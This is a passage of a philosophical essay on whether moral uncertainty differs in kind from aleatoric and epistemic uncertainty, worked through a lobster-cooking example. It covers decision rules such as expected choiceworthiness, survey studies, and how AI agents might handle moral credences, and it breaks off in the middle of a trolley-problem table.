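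Bradley and Drechsler's alternative to cognitivism, which they call "non-reductive", leaves a cook's moral uncertainty in the cook's utilities. They illustrate the view with rain. A person's probability for rain reflects how unsure they are whether it will rain. Their utility for rain reflects their uncertainty about how good rain would be, rather than about whether it is good. That uncertainty could remain even after they learned everything about the weather and about how much people dislike getting wet.

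Bradley and Drechsler concede that nothing in formal decision theory has to change if the uncertainty is mild enough for the person to settle on a single figure. The person still weights utilities by probabilities and picks the act with the highest total.

That concession weakens the case for a third kind. Suppose one cook is certain that boiling a lobster alive is as bad as losing £3, while another is unsure and has settled on £3 as a compromise. Decision theory gives both cooks the same utility and predicts the same choices. Bradley and Drechsler suggest that uncertainty can show up as a preference for mixtures, because someone who can't tell which of two goods is better may want a few of each, but someone who just likes variety would want the same thing.

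The entropy formula can distinguish between people who make the same forecast, because it includes the latent variable J. The non-reductive view has no such variable, because it doesn't assume there is a fact about value for J to represent.

For severe uncertainty, Bradley and Drechsler replace the single figure with a set of utility functions. Each function is one way the person might resolve their uncertainty, and the person discards it if experience or deliberation shows it to be untenable. Suppose stunning a lobster before boiling it would cost the cook £3. The cook has a credence of 0.6 that lobsters feel pain, and thinks that if they do, boiling one alive is as bad as losing between £2 and £12. The expected badness of boiling it alive then ranges from £1.20 to £7.20, so stunning is worth £3 under some of the cook's utility functions but not others.

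The cook needs a way to turn the set into a decision. Bradley and Drechsler mention using the average utility in the set, the lowest utility, or a weighted average of the highest and lowest, but they don't choose among them. If the cook goes by the lowest utility, boiling alive counts as a loss of £7.20, so the cook should stun the lobster. If the cook instead gives four-fifths of the weight to the highest utility and one-fifth to the lowest, the loss is only £2.40, so the cook should boil it alive.

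A set of utility functions contains no probabilities over its members, so it has no entropy, and the standard formula can't classify the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. But the formula also can't classify uncertainty about the black balls in Ellsberg's urn, which is empirical. If an uncertainty has to be represented by a set, it is severe, but it need not belong to a third kind. The non-reductive view still differs from its rivals in holding that moral uncertainty isn't about facts, but that is a claim about ethics, and the mathematics doesn't support it. Bradley and Drechsler don't try to decide between the views.

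### Uncertainty about the loss

Another argument starts from how machine learning researchers measure uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues measure it as the expected loss of the best available action, which requires a loss function. The cook with the unreliable lorry knew what a spare or missing lobster would cost, but nobody has told the cook how much loss to assign to a lobster's pain. If moral uncertainty is about the loss function itself, this method seems unable to measure it.

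One way to handle moral uncertainty is to put a probability distribution over loss functions. For example, a cook might be certain that lobsters feel pain but think there is a 50% chance that the pain counts morally. Stunning the lobster first costs £3 whether or not the pain counts.

| | Boil alive | Stun first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the pain doesn't count | 0 | 3 |
| Loss if the pain counts | 10 | 3 |
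| Average loss | 5 | 3 |

The cook should stun the lobster, which has an expected loss of 3. A cook who knew which loss function was right would lose either 0 or 3, for an average of 1.5, so the knowledge is worth 1.5. The calculation is the same as for the lorry, except that the latent variable is now which loss function is right.

The reply requires the cook to list the candidate loss functions, give each a probability and, above all, put them on a common scale. If we multiply both losses in the second row by 0.4, they become 4 and 1.2. Stunning is still the better choice on that row alone, because boiling alive is still ten-thirds as bad. But the average loss is now 2 for boiling alive and 2.1 for stunning, so the cook should boil the lobster alive.

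The cook could fix the scale by assuming that losing £3 is equally bad on both views. However, someone who thinks a lobster's pain counts might also think a restaurant's profits matter less than cooks suppose. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, reports that philosophers see such comparisons between views as one of the main challenges for theories of choice under moral uncertainty, and they have proposed several methods for making them.

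Even with a common scale, the result can depend on small differences in the numbers. In Theisen's example, a gynaecologist is 70 per cent certain that a 12-week fetus lacks the kind of moral status that would make an abortion wrong. Theisen gives a value of −100 to performing the abortion if the fetus has that status, −40 to refusing if it doesn't, and zero to the other two outcomes. Refusing then has an expected value of −28, slightly better than −30 for performing the abortion. If the −40 were −50, performing it would be better.

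A cook could also doubt whether averaging is the right way to combine loss functions. Sepielli counts such higher-level uncertainty among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. The cook could assign probabilities to different ways of combining the loss functions, but would then need a way to use those probabilities.

These difficulties don't show that uncertainty about the loss is a third kind. An engineer who starts to doubt a thermometer she has relied on is uncertain about something assumed in the original model, and that uncertainty is ordinary ignorance. The cook's uncertainty about the loss is also ignorance, as long as there is a right loss function. If there isn't one, it is unclear what the probabilities in the cook's calculation are probabilities of.

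### Refining one's values

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which they define as uncertainty about states of the world, from axiological uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the nature, content or scope of one's own values. They argue that reducing axiological uncertainty is not just another way of reducing epistemic uncertainty.

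In the main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and whatever one gains the other loses. Then they stop to think or talk, and realize there are several ways to divide it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so both prefer splitting it that way to the division they first had in mind.

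London and Mohseni model this kind of reflection as splitting an option A into two more specific versions. Before reflecting, the person values A at U₀(A). Afterwards they will value the two versions at u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of the first version given A. The values must satisfy what London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

A person's present valuation of an option (u₁) must equal the valuation they expect to have after more careful thought (u₂). A cook who expects to think worse of boiling lobsters after reflection should think worse of it already. The person must also think it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

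London and Mohseni prove from these two conditions that splitting one's best option before choosing has a strictly positive expected value. The larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and exceeds it whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. A person who reflects can pick the better of A's two versions instead of getting their average.

For example, suppose a cook values serving lobster at 4 but hasn't thought about whether to stun it first or boil it alive, and is equally likely to do either. The cook thinks there is an even chance that, on reflection, the method will matter, so that serving a stunned lobster is worth 7 and serving one boiled alive is worth 1. Otherwise both are worth 4. The two methods average 4 in either case, as the principle requires. But after reflecting, the cook can choose the better method and get 7 or 4, which averages 5.5, so the expected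 gain from reflecting is 1.5. If reflection takes effort, and each further split has a smaller expected gain than the one before, London and Mohseni show that the cook should keep going until the expected gain is no longer worth the effort.

Similarly, a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that, under certain conditions, free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. But London and Mohseni point out that this guarantee can fail when other people react to the evidence. Suppose two restaurants are each waiting for a crate of lobsters, and they know that one crate has spoiled but not which one. A full crate of good lobsters is worth 10 to either restaurant, and half a crate is worth 8. If they agree to share the good crate, each is sure of 8. If both had learned which crate had spoiled before agreeing, the restaurant with the good crate would have refused to share.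 Each would then have faced an even chance of 10 or nothing, worth only 5 on average.

London and Mohseni prove that value refinement can still help in some strategic settings. They consider two players, each with two options, whose gains and losses always cancel out. If one player splits an option into two versions, the highest total payoff the players can reach in equilibrium rises above zero on average (in equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing strategy alone). This happens because both players sometimes prefer the same version, so the other version drops out and both benefit. The result doesn't hold if the players are sure that their gains and losses will keep cancelling out, as in chess or poker. In a separate result about bargaining, both parties expect to gain from refinement. If one party wants only an orange's seeds and the other only its rind, dividing it that way gives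 each twice as much of what they want as an even split would.

These results don't show that refinement is always safe where evidence is dangerous. In other games, extra options can hurt the players. For example, two restaurants that must charge the same price may both make a healthy profit, and both may lose it if each can undercut the other.

### Learning about values or learning about options

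The arborist and the baker may not learn anything about their values. The arborist may have wanted seeds all along, and the baker may have wanted rind. They discover an arrangement they hadn't thought of, which makes their original uncertainty closer to what Bradley and Drechsler call modal uncertainty, or uncertainty about what is possible.

To separate the two kinds of learning, suppose the cook had noticed the two methods of killing a lobster but hadn't yet reflected on how much the difference matters. The expected value would be 5.5 for serving a stunned lobster and 2.5 for one boiled alive, so the cook would choose stunning and do just as well on average as after reflection. The cook's whole gain of 1.5 therefore comes from noticing the options.

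Now suppose the cook thinks it equally likely that, on reflection, stunning will seem worth 7 and boiling alive 1, or the reverse. Noticing that there are two methods adds nothing, because each has an expected value of 4. Reflecting before choosing guarantees 7, so the whole gain of 3 comes from learning about values.

London and Mohseni's theorem covers both cases without distinguishing them. In the second case, we could get the same result by treating the valuation the cook would reach on reflection as a latent variable. Learning that valuation is worth 3 for the same reason that checking the lorry's refrigeration was worth 85p. So when the uncertainty really is about values, it has the same structure as epistemic uncertainty. London and Mohseni contrast their approach with Cyert and DeGroot's, which treats a person's values as an unknown parameter to learn about, but the main addition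 in their own model is a way for people to change how they describe their options.

London and Mohseni also apply their model to dilemmas. Suppose a cook cares about both kindness and a good dinner, but doesn't know how to weigh one against the other. In 1990 the philosopher Isaac Levi modelled this as uncertainty about the right weights for fixed values. London and Mohseni show that splitting an option into different versions can sometimes reveal one that is better by every value the person holds, so the person doesn't need weights to choose. They accept that this bypasses uncertainty about the weights without resolving it. A cook who found a painless way to kill lobsters would no longer have to decide how much the lobsters' pain counts, but would be just as unsure about it as before.

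Axiological uncertainty also differs from moral uncertainty in its subject. London and Mohseni describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments a person already endorses. That person could know exactly what those commitments are and still wonder whether they are the right ones.

### If moral judgments are not beliefs

The argument from non-cognitivism is a stronger reason to treat moral uncertainty as a third kind. If moral judgments are desires, intentions or other attitudes rather than beliefs, a credence can't represent moral uncertainty directly.

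According to Theisen's review, the philosopher Michael Smith argued in 2002 that such attitudes have too little structure to represent both how strong a moral judgment is and how certain the person is of it. Suppose one cook is certain that boiling lobsters alive is a minor wrong, while another thinks there is a small chance that it is a terrible one. They may be equally reluctant to do it. A believer's state of mind can represent both how bad the act would be and how likely it is to be that bad, but a desire to avoid the act seems to have only its strength. The single utility of £3 on Bradley and Drechsler's non-reductive view has the same problem.

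Some non-cognitivists, including James Lenman, reply by adding an ordinary belief to the attitude and treating moral uncertainty as uncertainty about whether that belief is true. Bykvist and Olson argued in 2009 that such hybrid accounts don't meet Smith's challenge. Even if they did, they wouldn't support a third kind of uncertainty, because the uncertainty would be ignorance of an ordinary fact.

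Sepielli and Staffel instead use attitudes with more than one level. A cook might be strongly averse to boiling lobsters but only weakly in favour of having that aversion. The strength of the first attitude could represent how bad boiling is, and the strength of the second how certain the cook is. To work like a credence, the second strength must follow the rules of probability, so we need a reason why someone's support for an attitude and their support for its opposite should add up to one. Staffel takes up this problem. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, approach the question by studying people's actual degrees of confidence in moral judgments. If the strengths do behave like probabilities, we can calculate their entropy, but it would measure how divided a person's attitudes are, not how much the person doesn't know.

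Makins (2021) suggests a simpler account, which Theisen also describes. Attitudes vary in strength, duration and consistency with one another. What looks like moral uncertainty may be ambivalence, such as the cook's conflicting desires to please the customer and to spare the lobster. On this account, there is no J for the cook to learn and no chance process involved, so moral uncertainty would be neither epistemic nor aleatoric.

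One could object that ambivalence isn't uncertainty. Robinson and Steele (2022), who also explain moral uncertainty as conflict between attitudes, face a related difficulty. In its simplest form, their account doesn't distinguish someone who is torn between two moral perspectives from someone who is certain that a compromise between them is correct. Makins could answer that the first person's attitudes are less consistent than the second's. But consistency is not obviously the same as certainty, since a cook can feel torn about boiling a lobster while being quite sure that it is wrong.

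Moral uncertainty is a third kind of uncertainty if non-cognitivism is true and ambivalence counts as uncertainty. Both assumptions are controversial. For example, MacAskill and colleagues regard non-cognitivism as incompatible with moral uncertainty. If they are right, a convinced non-cognitivist has no moral uncertainty to classify.

### Taxonomies that list it separately

Writers on risk often list moral uncertainty separately for practical reasons. Tannert, Elvers and Jandrig (2007), in *The ethics of uncertainty*, divide uncertainty into objective and subjective forms. Their two objective forms are close to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. "Epistemological" uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that research can close, while "ontological" uncertainty comes from random features of complex systems such as financial markets and ecosystems. Subjective uncertainty is an inability to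 apply appropriate moral rules, and it also has two forms. In the first, which they call moral uncertainty, no specific rule applies to the case, so people must rely on more general ones, such as the Hippocratic Oath. In the second, people are uncertain about the moral rules themselves and fall back on intuition.

This taxonomy is mainly a guide to what a decision-maker should do. Tannert and colleagues think research becomes a moral duty when it can close a gap in knowledge and people's lives or health are at stake. More research won't help someone who already has the facts but lacks a rule. A cook who was trained to kill mammals humanely, but not crustaceans, is in roughly this position. But the cook's uncertainty could still be ignorance, since the cook doesn't know which rule applies, and different kinds of ignorance can require different responses.

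Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020) argue in *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties* that people who manage risks should consider normative uncertainties as well as scientific and technical ones. They define normative uncertainties as situations where several incompatible options are each partly defensible morally, or where no option is fully defensible. This definition doesn't require anyone to be unsure. A cook could be certain that boiling the last lobster and disappointing a dying customer would each be partly wrong. The cook would then face a normative uncertainty in this sense, but would have none of the uncertainty that entropy measures.

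Other writers use the term differently. In *Introduction*, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) include ethical questions and doubts about theories of rational choice and knowledge in "severe uncertainty", along with unknown models and probabilities. For Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026), in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, normative uncertainty arises when stakeholders disagree about values, even if each of them is certain. *Normative Uncertainty in Solar Climate Engineering Research Governance* uses the phrase for decisions made under limits on knowledge that nobody can remove. In all these taxonomies, decision-makers need to think about values, but a situation without a good option, a disagreement and an unanswerable question are different things, so the taxonomies aren't independent discoveries of the same third kind of uncertainty.

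### How other people understand moral uncertainty

In *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, psychologists Theisen and Germar (2024) developed a questionnaire to test whether people who aren't philosophers distinguish moral uncertainty from uncertainty about facts. They asked 265 people to recall a moral question they were unsure about and rate statements about their uncertainty. The statements that people tended to rate alike formed three groups: lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about the moral evaluation itself.

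In a second study, Theisen and Germar had 402 people each read eight scenarios, and varied how certain the facts were and how strongly the values conflicted. The three groups appeared again. Less certain facts mainly raised scores for factual uncertainty, and stronger value conflicts mainly raised scores for moral uncertainty. Each change also had a smaller effect on the other scores, partly because the questionnaire also measures how uncertain people are overall.

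The results are good evidence that ordinary people separate questions of fact from questions of value. They don't show that moral uncertainty belongs beside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Consequences can be unclear because of ignorance as well as chance, so "lack of information" and "unclear consequences" don't correspond exactly to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Theisen also asked what it means to be uncertain about a moral question. The two studies had 182 and 183 participants, mostly recruited through German university mailing lists. For each of several issues, such as whether a state may limit immigration, participants chose among four interpretations of what being uncertain about it meant. The table shows the answers for issues that they themselves classified as moral.

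| What the uncertainty consists in | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing one's own view | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| Not knowing the view of one's culture or society | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Not knowing the objectively correct answer | 20.2% | 11.8% |
| Having conflicting feelings or attitudes | 34.8% | 16.6% |

The share choosing conflicting attitudes fell by half after Theisen changed the wording. In the first study, participants could choose that option and still think the question had a correct answer. In the second, the option stated that the uncertainty was not about which answer was correct. Only the second version describes something like Makins's ambivalence, and only about a sixth of the answers favoured it. Participants who gave non-cognitivist answers to a separate question about the nature of morality were more likely to choose it.

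More than 70 per cent of the answers in the second study treated moral uncertainty as uncertainty about a person's own view or their society's. Those views are facts about people, so most participants described something closer to ignorance of an empirical fact than to a third kind of uncertainty. They also expected to be able to reduce it. When Theisen asked how, the most popular methods were reflecting on one's own views, at 35.6 per cent of answers, and listening to experts, at 33.3 per cent. Only 3.2 per cent of answers were that nobody could reduce it deliberately.

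These answers show what students and other volunteers in Germany mean by moral uncertainty. The respondents could be wrong about its nature, even if they can tell when they are morally uncertain.

### Uncertainty about the frame

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, adds a different third kind, frame uncertainty, to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It is uncertainty about whether the frame of an analysis (its variables, categories and type of model) is adequate for the problem. Fauriat also calls it "ontological" uncertainty, which is confusing because Tannert and colleagues use that name for the effects of chance. Other writers call it deep or Knightian uncertainty.

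Fauriat's central claim is that whatever an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars. In an old philosophical example, a farmer feeds a turkey every morning, and the turkey grows more confident each day that the feeding will continue. Its confidence is highest just before the farmer kills it for a holiday. The turkey reasons correctly from its data, using a model that has no category for holidays. Fauriat thinks no formal method can fully solve this problem, since any method for checking an analysis's frame would need a frame of its own. The remedies are practical, such as asking outsiders to criticise the analysis or imagining in advance how it might fail.

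Young's three-way division is different again, because it concerns only variables that are already in the model.

Moral uncertainty and frame uncertainty can occur separately. A cook who is evenly split between two familiar moral views may have no doubts about the frame, and an engineer who has left a variable out of a model may face no moral question. But the two overlap when an analysis takes its loss function for granted. If a restaurant's accounts include only money, a lobster's pain doesn't affect them, even if the cook worries about it. The cook can add the pain to the loss function, with probabilities for how much it counts. Neither moral considerations nor facts can be added this way if nobody has thought of them yet.

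## Whether the classification changes what an agent should do

A cook has to decide tonight whether to boil a live lobster. Some philosophers think the kind of uncertainty makes no difference to that decision, because the cook should weigh moral and factual doubts in the same way. Others think the cook's moral doubts should carry no weight. Even if the kind of uncertainty doesn't affect tonight's decision, it could still affect what the cook should do before the next one, including whom to ask for advice.

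### Expected choiceworthiness

The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a moral theory favours it. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by one's credence in each theory. The philosopher Zanetti gives an example in an essay for the London School of Economics, in which someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and must choose between three options.

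| Option | Choiceworthiness on theory 1 | Choiceworthiness on theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

B has the highest expected choiceworthiness, although neither theory ranks it first. An agent who chose A or C would have an even chance of picking the worst option.

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness when the theories are comparable. A rival rule is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible, but the result depends on how one divides the theories. In one of their examples, Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. Her most credible theory is now the one that forbids killing,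 although she is as confident as before that some form of utilitarianism is right. Another rival rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. This avoids the problem of dividing theories but does not account for how wrong each option might be. If only a theory's top-ranked option is permissible, this rule would reject B in Zanetti's example.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can also lead to strange choices. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories on which C is worth 100 and A is worth nothing. The remaining 0.01 goes to a third theory, on which A is worth 9,999 and C is worth nothing. A then has an expected choiceworthiness of 99.99 and C has 99, so by this rule the person should choose A despite being 99 per cent sure that it is worthless. Few people would object to building Sepielli's million-dollar asteroid deflector, which is justified by the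 same kind of arithmetic. But it is much easier to compare the end of humanity with a million dollars than to compare 9,999 on one theory with 100 on another.

### Arguments for equal treatment

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should respond to moral uncertainty by the same rule as to empirical uncertainty, whatever that rule is. If people should be extra cautious about bad outcomes under empirical uncertainty, then on this view they should be equally cautious under moral uncertainty.

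One argument for using the same decision rule under moral and empirical uncertainty is that an exception for morality would be arbitrary. Claims about biology also differ from other claims, but nobody thinks that biology needs its own decision rule. The necessity of moral truths doesn't justify an exception either. If the 1,000th digit of π is a 7, that is a necessary truth too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the digit should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it is a 7.

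MacAskill and colleagues also point out that people can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Suppose Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat any animal that counts as a person, but doesn't know whether a chicken does. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two doubts called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

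Zanetti questions whether anyone could be in Sophie's position. A morally uncertain person hesitates between moral views, so they must know what those views are and what they imply, and should be able to work out how much of their uncertainty is moral. This seems to expect too much of them. Even for a cook who could state every credence exactly, the moral share of the 0.881 bits of uncertainty about boiling was either 0.600 or 0.396 bits, depending on which question came first. Sophie still has a good reason to find out what her doubt is about, because she could then decide whether to consult a biologist or a philosopher. She would have this reason even if the same decision rule applied to both kinds of uncertainty.

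Zanetti replies to the charge of arbitrariness by noting that risk analysts often treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. This can be reasonable. If one lobster in twenty dies in transit, a restaurant that orders 400 can expect about 20 deaths, and the number will usually be between 11 and 29. Chance largely averages out over a big order, but uncertainty about whether a lobster's pain counts does not, because if it counts for one lobster, it presumably counts for all 400. A cautious restaurant might therefore worry more about the moral question than about deaths in transit. However, uncertainty about whether lobsters feel pain is empirical, and it doesn't average out either. The comparison with risk analysis is therefore a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from chance, but not from ignorance of facts.

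### Putting theories on one scale

Expected choiceworthiness, like an average over loss functions, needs a common scale. The asteroid case has one, because all the moral views that people find plausible imply that losing a million dollars matters far less than losing humanity. Moral theories often share no such scale. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of killing one person to save fifty, which utilitarianism requires and a theory based on rights forbids. It is hard to say which theory puts more at stake in that choice. Other theories only rank acts, so that murder is worse than lying but not by any particular amount.

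Sepielli distinguishes between imposing a scale on moral theories and finding one that they already share. Ted Lockhart proposed imposing one by giving every theory's best option in a decision the same score, and every theory's worst option the same lower score. Lockhart defended this as a fair way to treat the theories, but Sepielli replies that theories cannot be treated fairly or unfairly.

Sepielli thinks some moral theories share a scale. Suppose a student learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. The student concludes that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be trivial. Cruelty to humans is equally bad on the old view and the new one, so the student can use it to compare the two. Sepielli accepts that in many other cases a comparison is impossible or too rough to be useful.

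Zanetti suggests treating each way of comparing moral theories as a scientific model, a simplification that may distort what it represents. Lockhart's method is one model. Another gives every theory's scores the same variance, and a third treats the theories as voters and uses only their rankings. Someone can then be unsure which model to use, and may reasonably be more cautious about that uncertainty than about the roll of a die.

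This caution would change the decision in the case with the 9,999. Lockhart's method would give the 9,999 and the 100 the same score, so C would beat A by 99 to 1. Equalising the variances or taking a vote weighted by credence gives the same ratio. A wins only if the person takes the original numbers at face value, so a person who wants an option that does well on several models should choose C.

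The drawback of this protection is that Lockhart's method gives a choice the same stakes under two theories even if one implies that it is trivial and the other that it is grave. The comparison with science doesn't provide a single rule either, because scientists have no agreed response to uncertainty about models. Zanetti mentions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has gradually moved from precise probabilities towards verbal levels of confidence, ranging from "very low" to "very high". Uncertainty about models is usually a form of epistemic uncertainty, so Zanetti's proposal doesn't require a third kind of uncertainty.

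Doubts about models, like doubts about how to combine loss functions, can lead to higher-level doubts without end. Sepielli points out that this regress isn't unique to morality, since people can also doubt their rules for handling factual risks. He expects the higher-level rules to converge on one action in many cases, or at least to exclude some options. If they don't, the person has to act without guidance.

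### The case for ignoring moral doubts

None of this would be necessary if the cook's moral doubts did not affect what the cook should do. Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that they usually do not. On this view, what people should do depends on what they believe about non-moral facts and on which moral theory is true. Their moral beliefs matter only as evidence about the non-moral facts. For instance, if a trusted adviser says that pressing a button might be gravely wrong, that is evidence that the button might kill someone.

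Harman compares two people who each see a 10 per cent risk of doing something gravely wrong. Barbara is a police officer who has promised to practise her shooting, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She obviously shouldn't shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Anyone who treats the two cases alike must conclude that Bob should break his promise if the supposed wrong is grave enough. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

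Harman's main argument is about blame. People are not to blame for an act if they did what they should have done given their beliefs. Anne, who gives her husband poison when she has every reason to think it is his medicine, is not to blame. Max works for the Mafia and is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances. If moral beliefs worked like factual ones, Max wouldn't be to blame either. Harman thinks he plainly is to blame, because he knows that he is killing innocent people.

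Brian Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), he denies that moral recklessness is a wrong, and argues that people who tried to avoid it would have an unpleasant motive, which Michael Smith called "moral fetishism". This is roughly a concern with being moral in place of a concern for other people and animals. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson holds that people should live up to the correct principles, even if those are not their own. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, he accepts that this view treats moral and factual uncertainty differently, but doesn't see that as a problem.

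Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, suggests treating moral uncertainty differently from empirical uncertainty because moral truths, unlike some empirical facts, are always accessible in principle. But the 1,000th digit of π is also accessible in principle, and someone with no time to calculate it should still bet as if the chance of a 7 were one in ten.

### The reply from rational consistency

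In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) replies that rational people act consistently with their beliefs about what they ought to do. Someone who believes he ought to fast in the desert, but goes to parties because he wants to, is irrational even if fasting is pointless.

To extend this to uncertainty, Tarsney adapts an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third would leave only minor symptoms. The doctor should prescribe the third, even though it is certainly not the best. In Tarsney's moral version, a world dictator is evenly divided between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values only human excellence. One plan for society would give each person 100 units of pleasure and no excellence, another would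 do the reverse, and a third would provide 95 units of each. Tarsney expects that nearly everyone in the dictator's position would choose the third plan and think they had good reason to.

If only the true theory mattered, the dictator should choose one of the two extreme plans, but would have no way of knowing which. Tarsney argues that reason can't require people to do what they could do only by a lucky guess. A follower of Harman might answer that the dictator should act on a best guess about morality, but then the dictator's moral beliefs would be guiding the choice after all. On Harman's view, a cook with a credence of 0.6 that lobsters feel pain has a strong reason not to boil one if their pain matters morally, and no such reason if it doesn't. A cook who doesn't know whether it matters can't follow this advice either.

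Tarsney answers the argument about blame by separating blame from rationality. Max could act consistently with his beliefs and still deserve blame. Tarsney adds that Max's belief is so obviously false to us that we find it hard to imagine he could be justified in it. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, instead replaces the person's own credence with an epistemic probability. Max's confidence would then not excuse him, because he has no good grounds for it. The same answer helps with Bob, whose speeches may give him a credence of 0.1 without giving him good reason for it.

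As for fetishism, Tarsney observes that a pilot can run through safety checks out of concern for the passengers without thinking of them at every step. Tarsney also endorses Sepielli's earlier point that a diner can refuse steak out of concern for the cow's suffering while being unsure whether that suffering matters morally. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field similarly uses cases like Jackson's to argue that the difference between moral and factual uncertainty is only apparent.

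Harman may be right that Bob would wrong Sue by refusing to teach her, since that is a claim about how he would treat her. But a person deciding what to do needs advice they can follow, and Tarsney's argument is stronger on that question.

### Matching the response to the uncertainty

If the cook should weigh moral and factual doubts in the same way, tonight's choice depends only on the probabilities and the stakes. The kind of uncertainty still affects what the cook should do beforehand, because it determines what could change those probabilities.

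| What the cook is unsure of | What might reduce the uncertainty | What to do about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this lobster will survive the journey | Nothing, if the cook already knows the process fully | Accept the risk or order a spare |
| Whether lobsters feel pain | Experiments and expert advice | Take cheap precautions |
| Whether the diners object to boiling | Asking them | Offer a choice of dishes |
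| Whether a lobster's pain counts morally | Argument, reflection, and the judgment of people whom the cook has reason to trust | Hedge, for instance by stunning the lobster first |

Empirical and moral uncertainty sometimes call for the same response. Stunning a lobster before cooking it is a sensible precaution whether the cook doubts that lobsters feel pain or that their pain matters, so a cook who can easily do this may not need to know which doubt they have. A philosopher's advice, like a biologist's, can be worth paying for, but only if it might change the decision. The more serious mistakes come from investigating the wrong question. For example, if a cook already believes that lobsters feel pain but is unsure whether that pain matters, another study of their nerves won't settle the question.

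### Systems with only two labels

An AI system can make the same mistake if it has only two labels for uncertainty. Suppose a kitchen robot requests more ratings when its uncertainty is epistemic and averages the ratings when its uncertainty is aleatoric. Ten raters split six to four on whether a lobster's pain counts morally.

If the robot labels the uncertainty epistemic, the company might collect 10,000 more ratings. If the split stays the same, the typical error in the estimated share of people who say yes will fall from about 15 percentage points to about half a point. The robot will then stop flagging the question, although the company may be no closer to knowing whether the raters are right.

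If the robot instead labels the uncertainty aleatoric, it will average the raters' scores. Say six raters give boiling a lobster alive a score of 9, four give it a 1, and all ten give stunning it first a 5.5. Boiling alive averages 5.8, so the robot chooses it. This is the same arithmetic as expected choiceworthiness with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so the result isn't necessarily wrong. But averaging assumes that a moral view deserves a credence equal to its share of the raters, and that both groups use the same scale. An engineer who regards the disagreement as noise has no reason to examine either assumption. A robot that learned from comparisons instead of scores would typically rank the options by Borda count, so its choice could also depend on which other options the company had included.

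In the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), Kirchhof and colleagues argue that two labels, aleatoric and epistemic, are too few for systems that converse with people. Some of their arguments also apply to moral questions, though the paper isn't about them. They warn that engineers who label an uncertainty aleatoric may decide it isn't worth reducing and so miss chances to improve the system. They also describe uncertainty that comes from the user, who may not have made clear what they want or may have left out something important. For instance, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country, which the user may not have specified. The system should then ask a follow-up question, though it must consider whether the user is likely to know the answer and how many questions they will tolerate.

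Kirchhof and colleagues want systems to explain any uncertainty that remains by giving the competing answers, the reasons for doubt and what could settle it. If an assistant told a cook only that boiling lobsters has a 60 per cent probability of being wrong, the cook would learn very little. The assistant would be more useful if it explained that the answer depends on whether lobsters feel pain, which biologists can study, and on whether their pain counts, which people dispute even when they agree about the biology. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that a number is better when the output goes to another program, and that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful for choosing training data.

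An agent that acts alone can't leave the moral question to a user, so it needs a rule for acting on its credences. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) gave their agents fixed credences in moral theories. They first considered maximising expected choiceworthiness, but saw that a theory would gain undue influence if its scores happened to be in smaller units, such as "micro-utils" instead of "utils". They then tried two voting methods, because they thought a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units.

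In one of their dilemmas, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man in front of the trolley. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the other theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad. With ten people in the group, the scores were:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Score on the other theory |
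|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |

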